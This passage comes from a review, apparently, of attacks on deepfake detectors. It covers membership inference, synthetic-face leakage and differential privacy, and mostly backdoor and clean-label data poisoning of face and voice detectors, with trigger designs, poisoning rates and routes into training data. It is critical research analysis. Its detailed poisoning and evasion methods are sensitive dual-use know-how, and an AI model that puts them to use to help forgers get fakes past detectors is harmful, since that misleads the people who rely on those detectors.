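Membership in a private collection, by contrast, can reveal sensitive facts about a person. If a bank trained a detector on the selfies people submit to open an account, membership would suggest that someone is a customer. If a support service trained one on sexual deepfakes that victims had reported, membership could reveal that somebody had made such images of a particular person. For a company that trains on its customers' uploads, the harm would depend on what they use the service for. For example, someone who uploads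 a recording may be in a legal dispute over it.

Domingo-Ferrer also argues that people can plausibly deny membership unless the dataset covers the whole population, because the matching record might belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode. This is less reassuring for faces, which are much more distinctive than a few table entries. The high false positive rates of membership attacks probably give people better grounds for denial.

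He sees little personal risk in property inference because it reveals facts about a dataset, not about particular people. For a detector, the risk is mainly to the people who rely on it, if a forger learns which fakes it will miss.

### Synthetic faces can leak real ones

A company might try to avoid these problems by replacing its customers' faces with generated ones. A deepfake detector would then have to learn to treat some generated faces as "real", which is awkward because its job is to detect them. The customers may not be protected either, because the generator also has to be trained on photographs of people, and these may be the customers' own.

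Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, examined six synthetic datasets made for training face-recognition systems. For each one, they used a face-recognition model to compare every synthetic image with every real image from the generator's training data, then checked the 1,500 most similar pairs by eye. In all six datasets, they found synthetic images that several observers agreed were leaked copies of real people, sometimes with a different pose or lighting. The makers of one dataset, DCFace, had already removed images that were too similar to the training data, but leaked faces remained.

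The study does not give a leakage rate. Nearly all the pairs that the search returned scored above a threshold at which the recognition model wrongly matches only 0.01% of pairs of different people on a standard test. Comparing 500,000 synthetic images with 500,000 real ones gives 250 billion pairs, so at that error rate about 25 million would match by chance. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did not treat a high score as proof, and they discarded images of children, who are hard for both software and people to tell apart, as well as images with no face and pairs that did not convince the observers.

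### Membership tests as an audit

Membership tests can also help people whose footage a developer used without permission. DeAlcala and colleagues designed theirs for this purpose, but found that developers can influence the result. In their repetition experiment, the test's accuracy fell from 84% to 76% for images that still appeared once per pass and rose to 87% for those repeated 30 times. A developer could therefore make certain images harder to identify as training data by repeating the others.

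They suggest that regulators could set training rules that make audits easier, such as a ban on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. Without dropout, the test's accuracy rose from 84% to 87%, while the recognition model's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 96.2%. Such a ban would probably help attackers too.

Privacy audits can also miss leakage. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes an attacker who supplies the code that someone else uses to train a model, and who can afterwards only query the model. The altered code let the attacker identify more than 99% of the training examples on average, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Common privacy audits missed the leak because revealing it required samples known only to the attacker.

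### Cheaper defences

Measures against overfitting take little effort and often make a model more accurate, but researchers disagree about how well they protect privacy. Domingo-Ferrer compares two earlier studies. One, which he co-wrote, concluded that dropout and similar techniques can offer a better balance of privacy and accuracy than differential privacy. The other found that dropout and stopping training early did not prevent language models from memorising random strings planted in their training data. He attributes part of the difference to the planted strings probably being outliers, which are easier to detect. A detector's training data also contain outliers, such as the singer with the bright line along her jaw, and these measures may protect them least.

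Removing duplicates should also reduce leakage, judging by the repetition experiment. Neighbouring video frames are nearly the same, so a team would have to take fewer frames from each clip as well as delete identical files. The detector might then learn less about how a face's appearance changes with movement or compression.

A service can also reduce leakage by rounding its scores. If it rounds to one decimal place, a training face at 0.998 and a new face at 0.98 both come back as 1.0. Customers then can't set a strict threshold or tell a confident verdict from a very confident one. An attacker can recover some of the lost detail by submitting slightly altered copies of a face and recording how much alteration it takes to change the answer. Rounding doesn't hinder a forger who probes the detector with known fakes, because the forger needs only the real-or-fake label.

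Query limits slow down an attacker who wants to test thousands of faces, but they hardly affect one who wants to know about a single person. In the likelihood-ratio attack, nearly all the work is training shadow models, which the attacker does privately. A few hundred queries may also fit within a normal customer's allowance, or the attacker can spread them over several accounts.

### Differential privacy

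Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible results,

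Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stricter privacy. δ is an allowance for failure, usually far below one divided by the number of training examples. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker does with the model, even if they have the weights.

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each training step, the program picks a random batch and calculates how each example would change the weights. It scales down any change larger than a fixed limit, so that no example has too much influence, and adds random noise before updating the weights. It separately calculates the total privacy loss over all the steps.

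Mokhtari and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on two sets of medical images, EyePACS (photographs of the retina) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). The table gives their results for a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned in full. The second and third columns show the most that any membership attack could achieve, calculated from the definition with δ ignored.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest probability of membership, starting from 1% | AUC on EyePACS | AUC on CheXpert |
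|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 69.3% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| No privacy | 100% | 100% | 83.6% | 87.6% |

At ε = 1 the guarantee is strong. The singer's score could raise the probability that her clip was in the training data from 1% to at most 2.7%, compared with 86% in the earlier example. But the AUC on EyePACS falls by 14 points. At ε = 8 the AUC falls by only 3 points on EyePACS and 5 on CheXpert, but the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Known attacks usually reveal far less than the guarantee's worst case allows, so training at ε = 8 may still help in practice.

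Other models did better on CheXpert. The best published results that Mokhtari and colleagues list are 86.3% at ε = 1 and 93.7% without privacy, though they come from different models with different pretraining. On CIFAR-10, the type of network in the table reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1. Pretraining on everyday photographs helps more with classifying other everyday photographs than with reading X-rays. A deepfake detector looks for faint traces of manipulation, so its accuracy losses may be closer to the medical ones. Developers would also have to replace batch normalization, a standard component of Xception, because it mixes information from different images, which prevents DP-SGD from limiting each image's effect.

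The definition also causes a problem for video because it protects one entry, and a person may have many. If each frame is an entry and ε is 1, removing 32 frames of someone can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e³², about 80 trillion, which is no protection. A team would have to count all of a person's footage as one entry, and would probably need more noise to hide it. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) applies differential privacy to identities in this way, but to release altered images of people rather than to train a classifier.

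Domingo-Ferrer thinks differential privacy is often unnecessary, because it can reduce accuracy by ten points or more and real attacks are weaker than the literature suggests. This argument is persuasive for a detector trained on public clips, but a leak from one trained on victims' files could do much more harm. The surest protection is to leave those files out of the training data.

Differential privacy would not stop a forger from finding a detector's blind spots. It hides the effect of a single example, but training data usually includes thousands of examples of each deepfake method. If the noise it adds makes the detector less accurate on rare kinds of fake, the detector may have more blind spots.

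## How does poisoned training data give an attacker control of a detector?

An attacker who poisons training data can teach a classifier a rule its developers never intended, for example that any face with a small chessboard in the corner is real. In experiments on face detectors, attackers needed to mislabel at most 5% of the training faces to control the verdict on nearly every face they later marked. These experiments assume that the attacker can get altered faces into the training set with the labels they want. How hard that is depends on where the developers get their data.

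### What changes in the training

Yuan, Dong and Li (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, write the training of a detector as a search for the weights that give the smallest total loss:

min_θ Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training face, yᵢ is its label, f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, and L is the loss on one face. To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a small group of faces, adds a trigger δᵢ to each, and gives them all the label y* that the detector should later return. The sum then has two parts:

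min_θ [ Σ_clean L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_poisoned L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), y*) ]

The training program treats altered and unaltered examples alike because it has no information about which ones the attacker altered. A large network can usually reach a low error on both by judging ordinary faces on traces of manipulation and marked faces on the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to access the training program or know what type of network the developers use.

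An attacker may poison training data to make the detector less accurate on everything, to get one particular fake past it, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful to most forgers because the same trigger can work on fakes made after the attacker altered the data.

### Wrong labels at random

Cao and Gong were the first to systematically study how well detectors resist such attacks. They extracted six datasets from FaceForensics++ and DFDC, each with 0.9 to 1.3 million faces, and trained the six classifiers described earlier. For the poisoning experiments they used the largest dataset, which combines the other five and has about 933,000 training faces. The classifier trained on this dataset without poisoning was 96% accurate.

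The first attack flipped labels at random, from real to fake and from fake to real. Flipping about 25% of the labels (about 233,000 faces) lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, and flipping 37.5% lowered it by 7. At 50%, the classifier classified every test face as real.

Cao and Gong suspect that the detector survives because correctly labelled faces still outnumber the others. A short calculation supports this. Suppose that the network cannot tell the fakes in some group apart, and that the attacker has relabelled a share q of them as real. If the network gives each one a probability p of being fake, its average loss on the group is

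−(1 − q) ln p − q ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 1 − q. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the best answer for these faces is a 75% probability of being fake. The network is less confident than it should be, but at a threshold of 50% its verdict is still right. When q reaches one half, the best answer is 50% and a slight imbalance can tip the verdict. The training set had slightly more real faces than fake ones, which may be why the classifier then called everything real.

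The network could lower its loss further by memorising each mislabelled face. That would have little effect on how it classifies other faces, because faces picked at random share no feature that sets them apart from the rest.

### One chosen fake

Wrong labels should do more damage if the attacker concentrates them around one target. *Investigating Robustness of Deepfake Detectors under Feature Collision Data Poisoning Attacks*, a University of Edinburgh student dissertation (Murphy, 2024), describes a 2021 experiment of this kind by Cole Dalton Russell. Russell wanted a detector to accept one chosen fake from FaceForensics++, so he took 50 to 250 other fakes made with the same source face and labelled them real. Murphy reports that the detectors were vulnerable, though each was trained on fakes from only one deepfake method.

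Murphy's own attack leaves the labels correct. It makes faint changes to genuine pictures so that the network's inner layers respond to them much as they respond to the target fake. This is meant to make the network label the fake "real" too. When Murphy used 50 such pictures and trained all the layers, the average probability that the target was real barely changed, going from 0.02% to 0.04%. When Murphy trained only the last layer, the average probability rose from 31% to 37% on one detector.

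The evidence is too thin to support Murphy's conclusion that detectors fine-tuned in this second way are definitely vulnerable. The increase was less than two standard errors over eight repetitions, and the detector was only 73% accurate before the attack. The failed attempts don't show that detectors are safe either, since fifty pictures are a tiny fraction of the training data and Murphy says that more might have worked.

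### A chessboard in the corner

Cao and Gong had much more success with a backdoor. They picked 5% of the training faces at random, about 47,000, put a chessboard pattern in the bottom right corner of each and labelled them all real. The pattern covered 0.1% of the image, or roughly 9 by 9 pixels. About half of the chosen faces were already real, so only about 23,000 received a false label. When they put the pattern on every test face, the classifier trained on this data labelled all of them real. The pattern worked only because of the poisoned training data, since a classifier trained on clean data still classified nearly all of the marked faces correctly.

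The calculation for flipped labels also explains this result. The network can easily distinguish faces with the chessboard, and all of them are labelled "real". The best prediction for these faces is therefore a 0% probability of being fake, however small their share of the dataset. During training, correctly labelled fakes tend to cancel the weight changes caused by similar fakes that were randomly mislabelled. But fakes with the chessboard all shift the weights towards treating it as a sign of a real face that outweighs any trace of manipulation. No clean face has a chessboard, so nothing in the clean data counteracts this shift.

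Cao and Gong do not report how accurate the poisoned classifier was on faces without the trigger, so their experiment can't show whether its developers would have noticed a problem. They also added the pattern after the face extractor had cropped the faces. A forger who uploads a whole video would have to place the pattern so that it appears in the corner of the crop in every frame and is still recognisable after compression.

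### Easier ways past the same detectors

A forger may not need to poison the training data, because random noise can stop a face extractor from finding faces. In another experiment, Cao and Gong added such noise to whole frames and ran the extractor Dlib on them. With a standard deviation of 0.2, Dlib found no face in 62% of the DFDC frames and about 10% of the FaceForensics++ frames. At 0.4, it found none in nearly all of the DFDC frames and about 85% of the FaceForensics++ frames. The results may differ because the makers of FaceForensics++ chose clips whose faces are easy to extract. Cao and Gong write that people can hardly see the noise even at 0.4, but that seems doubtful if they used the same −1 to 1 scale as for their stored face crops, where 0.4 is a fifth of the full range.

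They also tested each of the four FaceForensics++ classifiers on fakes from the three methods it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. The classifiers still recognised at least 97% of the genuine faces but caught at most 24% of the unfamiliar fakes, and usually fewer than 8%. Training on more varied fakes did not help, as a classifier trained on Face2Face, NeuralTextures and DeepFakes together caught only 2% of the FaceSwap fakes.

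A new deepfake method can evade detectors this narrow as well as a backdoor would, with much less work. Poisoning makes more sense against a detector that reliably detects unfamiliar fakes, or for an attacker who wants a trigger that will keep working as deepfake methods change.

### Designing the trigger and choosing the faces

The chessboard is easy to see, and Cao and Gong randomly chose which faces to put it on. In *Real is not True*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to make the pattern harder to see and choose the faces better, with an attack called Bad-Deepfake.

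The attacker starts with a clean detector and searches for one faint pattern that pushes its verdict towards "real" on as many faces as possible. The pattern covers the whole image but changes no pixel value by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search takes 50 steps, with the faces randomly cropped and flipped so that the pattern doesn't depend on an exact position. This pattern serves as the trigger. It exploits a weakness the detector already has, and poisoning reinforces that weakness.

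To choose the faces, Sun and colleagues train a detector on a trial set of poisoned examples and record which ones it "forgets", which means it learns the attacker's label but later gets it wrong again. Earlier research suggests that such examples contribute most to a backdoor. The researchers then discard the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, replace them with new random ones and repeat the process ten times. For an ordinary blended trigger, this selection raised the attack success rate by about 2 to 5 percentage points over random choice, and the optimised pattern did even better.

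Sun and colleagues claim an attack success rate of 100% against widely used detectors, but they tested only one type of network, SE-ResNeXt, on 50,000 images from one dataset, FaceForensics++. They poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training images, or roughly 240 to 950 faces. They chose the 2,500 test images at random from the full pool, so frames from the same video would usually be in both the training and test sets. The test therefore provides little evidence about videos the detector has never seen.

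To choose the faces, the attacker also needs the whole training set and must train ten detectors on it. Designing the trigger requires a working detector of a similar kind. Sun and colleagues compare their trigger with weaker ones but do not report how often it fools a detector trained on clean data, so some of its success may be evasion that does not depend on the poisoning.

### Making genuine faces look fake

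An attacker can also use a backdoor against someone who appears in a genuine recording, by making the detector label it fake. Yuan and colleagues mainly discuss fakes that pass as real, but in their main test with false labels they put triggers on 10% of the real training faces and labelled them fake. Half of the dataset was real, so this mislabelled 5% of it. The detector later mistook genuine faces with triggers for fakes.

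In one proposed attack, a data provider poisons a dataset and sells the triggers to forgers. A separate neural network makes each trigger, a faint pattern specific to a face and a passcode. To stop the detector from reacting to every pattern the network makes, the attacker also puts patterns from ten other passcodes on half of the real faces and leaves those labels correct. Across eight detectors, the attack succeeded on 98.8% to 100% of faces with the right passcode and on at most 2.2% with a wrong one. However, these extra patterns brought the altered share of the dataset to 30%, which would require control over much of the data.

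The backdoor also worked on other datasets. Detectors trained on poisoned FaceForensics++ faces classified 98% to 100% of Celeb-DF faces containing the trigger as fake, and 74% to 99% of those from DFDC. On ordinary faces from these datasets, the detectors were only slightly more accurate than guessing, so they might have classified some of the same genuine faces as fake without the trigger.

### Smiles as triggers in generated faces

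Some fakes show no real person because a neural network generated the face from scratch. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked a detector of such faces in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* They collected 30,000 real photographs and 30,000 faces generated by PGGAN and StyleGAN, and used four fifths of the images for training.

The attacker uses a facial feature as the trigger, generating faces with unusually wide smiles and getting them into the training data labelled as real. The attacker also adds the same faces without the wide smile, correctly labelled as fake. Without these correctly labelled images, the detector tended to accept all of the attacker's generated faces as real, with or without the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 2.78%, the attack success rate was 97.7% with the wide smile alone and 99.3% with a wide smile on an unusually young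 face.

Rare features work best because they overlap least with ordinary faces. When Han and colleagues made the smile less pronounced, the attack success rate fell to 86.3%, and making the faces younger as well raised it to 95.1%. A white square in the corner worked slightly better, at 99.8%, but was easier to notice. Twenty-two participants marked 61% of the images with the square as poisoned, compared with 9% of those with the wide smile and young face and 2% of the clean images.

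The attacker in this experiment had no access to the detector or its original training data, a more realistic condition than in Bad-Deepfake. But the detection task was easy, since the clean detector was 99.99% accurate. Han and colleagues also adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, a newer generator that creates images from written descriptions. There seems to be little later work on poisoning detectors of fully synthetic images.

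The table compares the experiments on face detectors that used false labels.

| Experiment | Effect of the trigger | Training images altered | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gong, chessboard | Fakes pass as real | 5% | About 100% | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues, faint pattern | Fakes pass as real | 0.5% to 2% | Up to 100% | Similar to a clean detector |
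| Han and colleagues, smile and young face | Generated faces pass as real | 2.78%, plus companion images | 99.3% | −0.15 points |
| Yuan and colleagues, passcode | Genuine faces pass as fake | 5%, plus 25% decoys | 98.8% to 100% | −1.3 to +1.7 points |

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any false labels, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, did.

### Voice detectors

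No published experiment appears to have poisoned a fake-voice detector. The closest evidence comes from systems that recognise words, speakers or emotions. *SpeechGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, began by poisoning a speech-recognition model with 247 recordings, 1% of its training data. Random noise, environmental noise and an ultrasonic pulse all worked as triggers, with attack success rates above 99%. On one network, accuracy on clean recordings was 92.7% before poisoning and at least 92.1% afterwards.

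*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) uses clicking sounds that vary in volume and position as triggers, and targets up to 50 speakers in the same model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), poisoning a larger share of the recordings raised the attack success rate, but high shares sharply reduced accuracy on clean recordings, which makes the attack easier to notice.

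The trigger can also be a synthetic voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack that ran recordings through FreeVC, a program that changes one speaker's voice into another's. The attack succeeded 99.94% of the time with 1% poisoning. A fake-voice detector is supposed to catch such speech, so an attacker using this trigger against one would in effect be labelling the output of one deepfake method as real. The detector would have to learn an exception for that method. It is unknown whether 1% poisoning would be enough, especially if the training data also contained correctly labelled FreeVC recordings.

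Researchers have applied a similar idea to face anti-spoofing systems, which are closely related to face deepfake detectors and check whether a camera is pointed at a live person or at something like a printed photograph. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes poisoning that makes such a system accept a specific spoof as live, and notes that very little research has addressed this threat.

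### Who could alter the training data?

The publisher of a dataset has the most control, since it supplies both the images and the labels. Yuan and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. For an established collection such as FaceForensics++, an outsider would need to break into the server that distributes the files or get help from someone on the team. Either would be a serious intrusion, but it could affect every detector later trained on the downloaded files.

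Mirrors of a dataset are probably an easier target. Developers have to apply for access to FaceForensics++, and extracting faces from the videos takes time, so they may prefer to download cropped faces from someone else's page. Whoever uploads the copy can alter any image or label. They also have the complete dataset, which the selection step in Bad-Deepfake requires. Developers who never had the original can't check the copy against it.

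An attacker who poisons data from the web has less control, because the developers assign the labels. But developers often assume that the footage they collect is genuine, as the FaceForensics++ team did with its YouTube clips. If someone had uploaded convincing deepfakes under the tags the team searched for, the team might have labelled them real, and the attacker would have introduced false labels without editing a label file. Fifty such clips would have made up 5% of the 1,000 originals.

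Such an attack could still fail. The attacker can't be sure that the developers will pick the clips. A pattern as faint as the one in Bad-Deepfake may not survive the website's compression, though a facial feature such as a wide smile would survive it better. A trigger in the background of a FaceForensics++ clip could also have ended up in the four fakes made from that clip, and their correct labels would have trained the classifier to ignore the trigger.

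Crowdsourced data lies somewhere in between. Cao and Gong used 47,000 triggered faces. An attacker could submit that many through social media accounts in about 90 video clips if the developers used every frame, since Cao and Gong got 367,000 real training faces from 720 FaceForensics++ clips, or about 510 per clip. However, they spread the trigger at random over the whole dataset, and a backdoor that comes from so few clips might be weaker. The attacker would also need the developers to accept the contributors' labels.

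Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of deepfake detector poisoning outside an experiment. Forgers may not have needed it, because new deepfake methods got past detectors anyway. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a well-made backdoor barely changes a detector's accuracy, and a triggered fake that passes as real gives nobody a reason to check the training data.

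## Does poisoning still work when every label is correct?

An attacker can plant a backdoor without a single false label. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the class they want the detector to output. To get fakes accepted as real, the attacker would add the trigger to genuine faces. In experiments on detectors trained on collected fakes, this has worked nearly as well as *dirty-label* poisoning, which uses false labels. Detectors that create their own training fakes by blending images are harder to poison this way, though Liang and colleagues designed a trigger that partly overcomes that problem.

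Correct labels make the tampering harder to notice. *Going In Style* (2022), a paper on audio backdoors, gives the example of Mozilla's Common Voice, a crowdsourced speech collection whose volunteers check each recording against its transcript. They would easily notice a wrong transcript, but not a trigger in a correctly transcribed recording. Correct labels matter less for hiding tampering in deepfake data because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, people can hardly tell a good fake from a real face and so would often miss a false label too.

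Software can catch some false labels that people miss. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by their loss. The 300 images with the highest losses included about 20 of the 100 that they had poisoned with a standard false-label attack. A developer could do the same with a small detector trained on trusted faces, but it would catch far fewer poisoned images if their labels were correct.

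Clean-label poisoning also requires less access, because developers who collect genuine videos will label them real without any help from the attacker.

### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

A network learns a trigger only if using it lowers the loss. If a network already gives a genuine face a 99% probability of being real, its loss on that face is 0.01, and a trigger can lower it by at most that much. If the attacker instead puts the trigger on a fake and labels it real, and the network gives that fake a 1% probability of being real, the loss is 4.6. *Narcissus* (2022) explains that the trigger is easy to learn from such an image because nothing else in it indicates that label.

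Turner and colleagues compared poisoning with false and correct labels on CIFAR-10, using a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of the image as the trigger. With false labels, 75 poisoned images were enough for a very successful attack. With correct labels, they marked up to 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, and the attack success rate rose above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

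They then made the marked images harder to classify. Before adding the trigger, they changed each image slightly so that a separately trained network would tend to misclassify it, while a person would still recognise what it showed. With this change, 75 correctly labelled images gave an attack success rate above 50% for half the classes. During training, the network's loss on these images was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower. When the researchers removed the trigger, the loss stayed high, which shows that the network relied heavily on the trigger.

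When Turner and colleagues added random noise to make the poisoned images harder to classify, a little noise helped the attack but a lot made it ineffective. They suspect that a network can learn to use the trigger on images with few other features without learning to let it override clear features. That would not be enough for a forger, who needs the trigger to override visible traces of manipulation.

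Deepfake detectors may be easier to poison with correct labels than classifiers of everyday objects are. A classifier can recognize a bird by its beak and feathers, but a genuine face differs from a good fake only in faint details, so the detector has fewer obvious features to learn instead of the trigger. When Yuan and colleagues put their trigger on 10% of the real training faces without making those faces harder to classify, the attack still succeeded 84% to 87% of the time on four networks.

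The shape of the trigger also matters. Yuan and colleagues tested several older triggers with correct labels. BadNet, a small patch, averaged a 66% attack success rate across four detectors, with only 25% on one of them. Blended, which lays a faint picture over the whole image, averaged 96%. The random cropping and flipping used in training may also weaken a patch more than an overlay. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, they made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but copying the trigger into all four corners made it effective again.

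### When a detector makes its own fakes

A detector trained on self-blended images learns only from genuine faces and blends made from them. If an attacker has put a trigger on a genuine face, both copies that go into the blend contain it, so the network trains on the trigger once labeled "real" and once labeled "fake". If the two versions of the trigger looked the same, the best prediction from the trigger alone would be a 50% probability of being fake, and the backdoor would fail. Liang and colleagues call this the *backdoor label conflict*. A detector trained on collected fakes doesn't have this conflict if the attacker puts the trigger only on real faces.

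But the two versions of the trigger do differ slightly, because the program shifts, resizes and recolours one copy of the face before blending. Most triggers look much the same after such changes. Liang and colleagues therefore look for a pattern δ that changes as much as possible when it moves by a few pixels:

max_δ E_{m,n} ‖T_{m,n}(δ) − δ‖₁

T_{m,n} shifts the pattern by m pixels vertically and n pixels horizontally. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, and E is the average over the possible shifts. A pattern does well if shifting it changes it a lot. For example, if a pattern has alternating light and dark vertical stripes one pixel wide, a sideways shift of one pixel changes every pixel. If the stripes are 20 pixels wide, the same shift changes only one pixel in 20. The formula averages over many shifts because some shifts leave even a narrow pattern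 unchanged, as a two-pixel sideways shift does with the one-pixel stripes.

The researchers score a pattern by how much each pixel differs from the average of a small square around it. Because faces in photographs vary in size, they train a neural network to produce patterns that score highly at any size. They add the pattern only to the part of the face that blending would replace, and make it fainter where the face is darker. The formula covers only shifts, but other steps in blending probably help the attacker too. Resizing smears a fine pattern, and where the mask mixes the two copies, light and dark pixels partly cancel out.

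Liang and colleagues tested the trigger on Xception, Face X-ray, and Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector. Xception was trained on collected fakes, while the other two train on fakes they make by blending images. They used FaceForensics++ and poisoned 10% of the videos, which would be 72 of the 720 genuine training clips. To measure the attack, they replaced all the real faces in the test set with fakes containing the trigger and recalculated the AUC. This "BD-AUC" is the chance that an ordinary fake gets a higher fake score than a fake with the trigger. A BD-AUC of 50% means the trigger has no effect.

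| Detector | Source of fakes | AUC before poisoning | AUC after poisoning | BD-AUC of best older trigger | BD-AUC of new trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Collected | 85.1% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Shiohara and Yamasaki | Self-blended | 92.3% | 92.1% | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Face X-ray | Blends of two people | 78.9% | 77.7% | 72.1% | 79.8% |

An attacker wouldn't need the new trigger against Xception, since three of the older ones had a BD-AUC above 99.6%. Against the two blending detectors, the older triggers were much weaker, and BadNet had no effect. The new trigger raised the BD-AUC by 16 points on the self-blending detector and by 8 points on Face X-ray.

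A BD-AUC of 84.5% doesn't mean that 84.5% of triggered fakes passed as real. If a trigger lowered a fake's score from 95% to 70%, the fake would rank below many ordinary fakes, but the detector would still flag it at a threshold of 50%. Liang and colleagues report that the self-blending detector gave fakes an average score of 56% without the trigger and 16% with it, so many triggered fakes would probably pass. Many ordinary fakes might pass too, since their average was only just above 50%.

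The label conflict also doesn't block older triggers in every test. When Liang and colleagues tested the same poisoned detectors on Celeb-DF, the older Blended trigger reached a BD-AUC of 95.7% on Face X-ray, compared with 72.1% on FaceForensics++. The researchers don't explain why Blended worked so much better on Celeb-DF. The new trigger reached 99.0% on Face X-ray and 97.4% on the self-blending detector.

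Their choice of pattern may also have made the attack look slightly stronger. For the self-blending detector, they tried squares from 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 pixels when scoring patterns, and the BD-AUC on FaceForensics++ ranged from 77.5% to 84.5%. They used the best size, 5 by 5, for the main results. An attacker who couldn't test different sizes on a similar detector might get a result near the bottom of that range, though it would still be better than any of the older triggers.

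A stronger pattern works better but is easier to see. Doubling the strength raised the BD-AUC on the self-blending detector to 92.6%. At the normal strength, the largest change to a pixel was about 11 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers showed 74 people fakes with different triggers and asked whether the images looked manipulated. They said yes to 37% of the images with the new trigger and 50% to 88% of those with older triggers. All the images were fakes, so some people may have been reacting to signs of the fake rather than to the trigger. Yuan and colleagues later described the pattern as a visible grid.

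### A trigger that depends on a passcode

Yuan and colleagues' passcode attack also has a version with correct labels. In both versions, the researchers penalise visible changes to the face and train the pattern-making network together with a second network that learns to recover the 100-bit passcode from the altered face. Someone who obtains the pattern-making network but not the passcode should therefore be unable to reproduce the trigger.

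In the version with correct labels, the pattern is also trained to make an existing detector misjudge the face, for the same reason that Turner and colleagues made their images harder to classify. A genuine face with this pattern looks fake to an ordinary detector. When that face is labelled "real", the detector being trained can lower its loss by learning to associate the pattern with that label. Training the pattern this way raised the attack success rate from 84–87% to 96–98% on four networks.

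The researchers took 10,000 real faces from FaceForensics++ and 10,000 fakes made with its DeepFakes method. They put the trigger on 10% of the real faces and kept the label "real". This time they put the patterns from other passcodes on half of the fakes, which kept the label "fake". They tested four general-purpose networks and four detectors designed for deepfakes.

| Detector | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy after poisoning with true labels | Attack success with false labels | Attack success with true labels | Highest success with a wrong passcode, true labels |
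|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97.3% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 90.9% | 1.8% |
| EfficientNet | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet | 97.5% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet | 96.3% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 93.0% | 8.5% |
| F3Net | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.4% |
| SRM | 98.6% | 97.9% | 98.8% | 90.1% | 6.4% |
| NPR | 96.3% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| FG | 98.5% | 98.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 4.4% |

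With correct labels, the attack succeeded on 90.1% to 97.7% of faces, and accuracy on ordinary faces changed by less than two percentage points. Wrong passcodes rarely worked, but they worked more often on DenseNet and SRM than on the other detectors.

The two attack success columns measure different attacks. With false labels, the trigger makes the detector classify genuine faces as fake, while with correct labels it makes fakes pass as real. The gap between the columns therefore may not show how much using correct labels reduces an attacker's success.

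As before, the extra patterns raised the altered share of the dataset from the stated 5% to 30%. The researchers report that the attack still worked when they added these patterns to only about a fifth of the fakes, which would lower the altered share to about 15%.

These extra patterns might create a second backdoor. In the version with correct labels, patterns from other passcodes appear only on fakes, so the detector may learn to treat them as a sign of a fake. Anyone with the pattern-making network could then make a genuine face look fake to the detector by using almost any wrong passcode. In the version with false labels, the extra patterns appear only on real faces and might help fakes pass as real. The tests with wrong passcodes measured only whether those passcodes triggered the main backdoor, so they don't show whether a second one exists.

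### Results on other datasets

Yuan and colleagues also took the detectors they had poisoned with correctly labelled FaceForensics++ images and tested them on faces from other datasets. The attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of Celeb-DF faces and 88% to 99.9% of DFDC faces. But as in the test with false labels, the detectors may have made many of the same mistakes without the trigger, because even unpoisoned detectors were only 48% to 62% accurate on these datasets.

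Suppose a detector is 55% accurate on equal numbers of real and fake faces and recognises 97% of the real ones. It then catches only 13% of the fakes and passes the other 87% as real. If every fake passes once the trigger is added, the attack success rate is 100%, but the trigger has helped only 13% of the fakes. Cao and Gong's classifiers also mistook fakes for real faces when the deepfake methods were unfamiliar. Yuan and colleagues report overall accuracy but not how many unmarked fakes passed, so their results on these datasets can't show how much the backdoor helped.

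In a more informative test, the researchers trained the pattern-making network on FaceForensics++, then used it to poison detectors trained and tested on Celeb-DF or DFDC. These detectors were 73% to 92% accurate on unmarked faces, and the attack with correct labels succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop the trigger on a public dataset and use it to poison a different one.

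### How much better is the passcode trigger?

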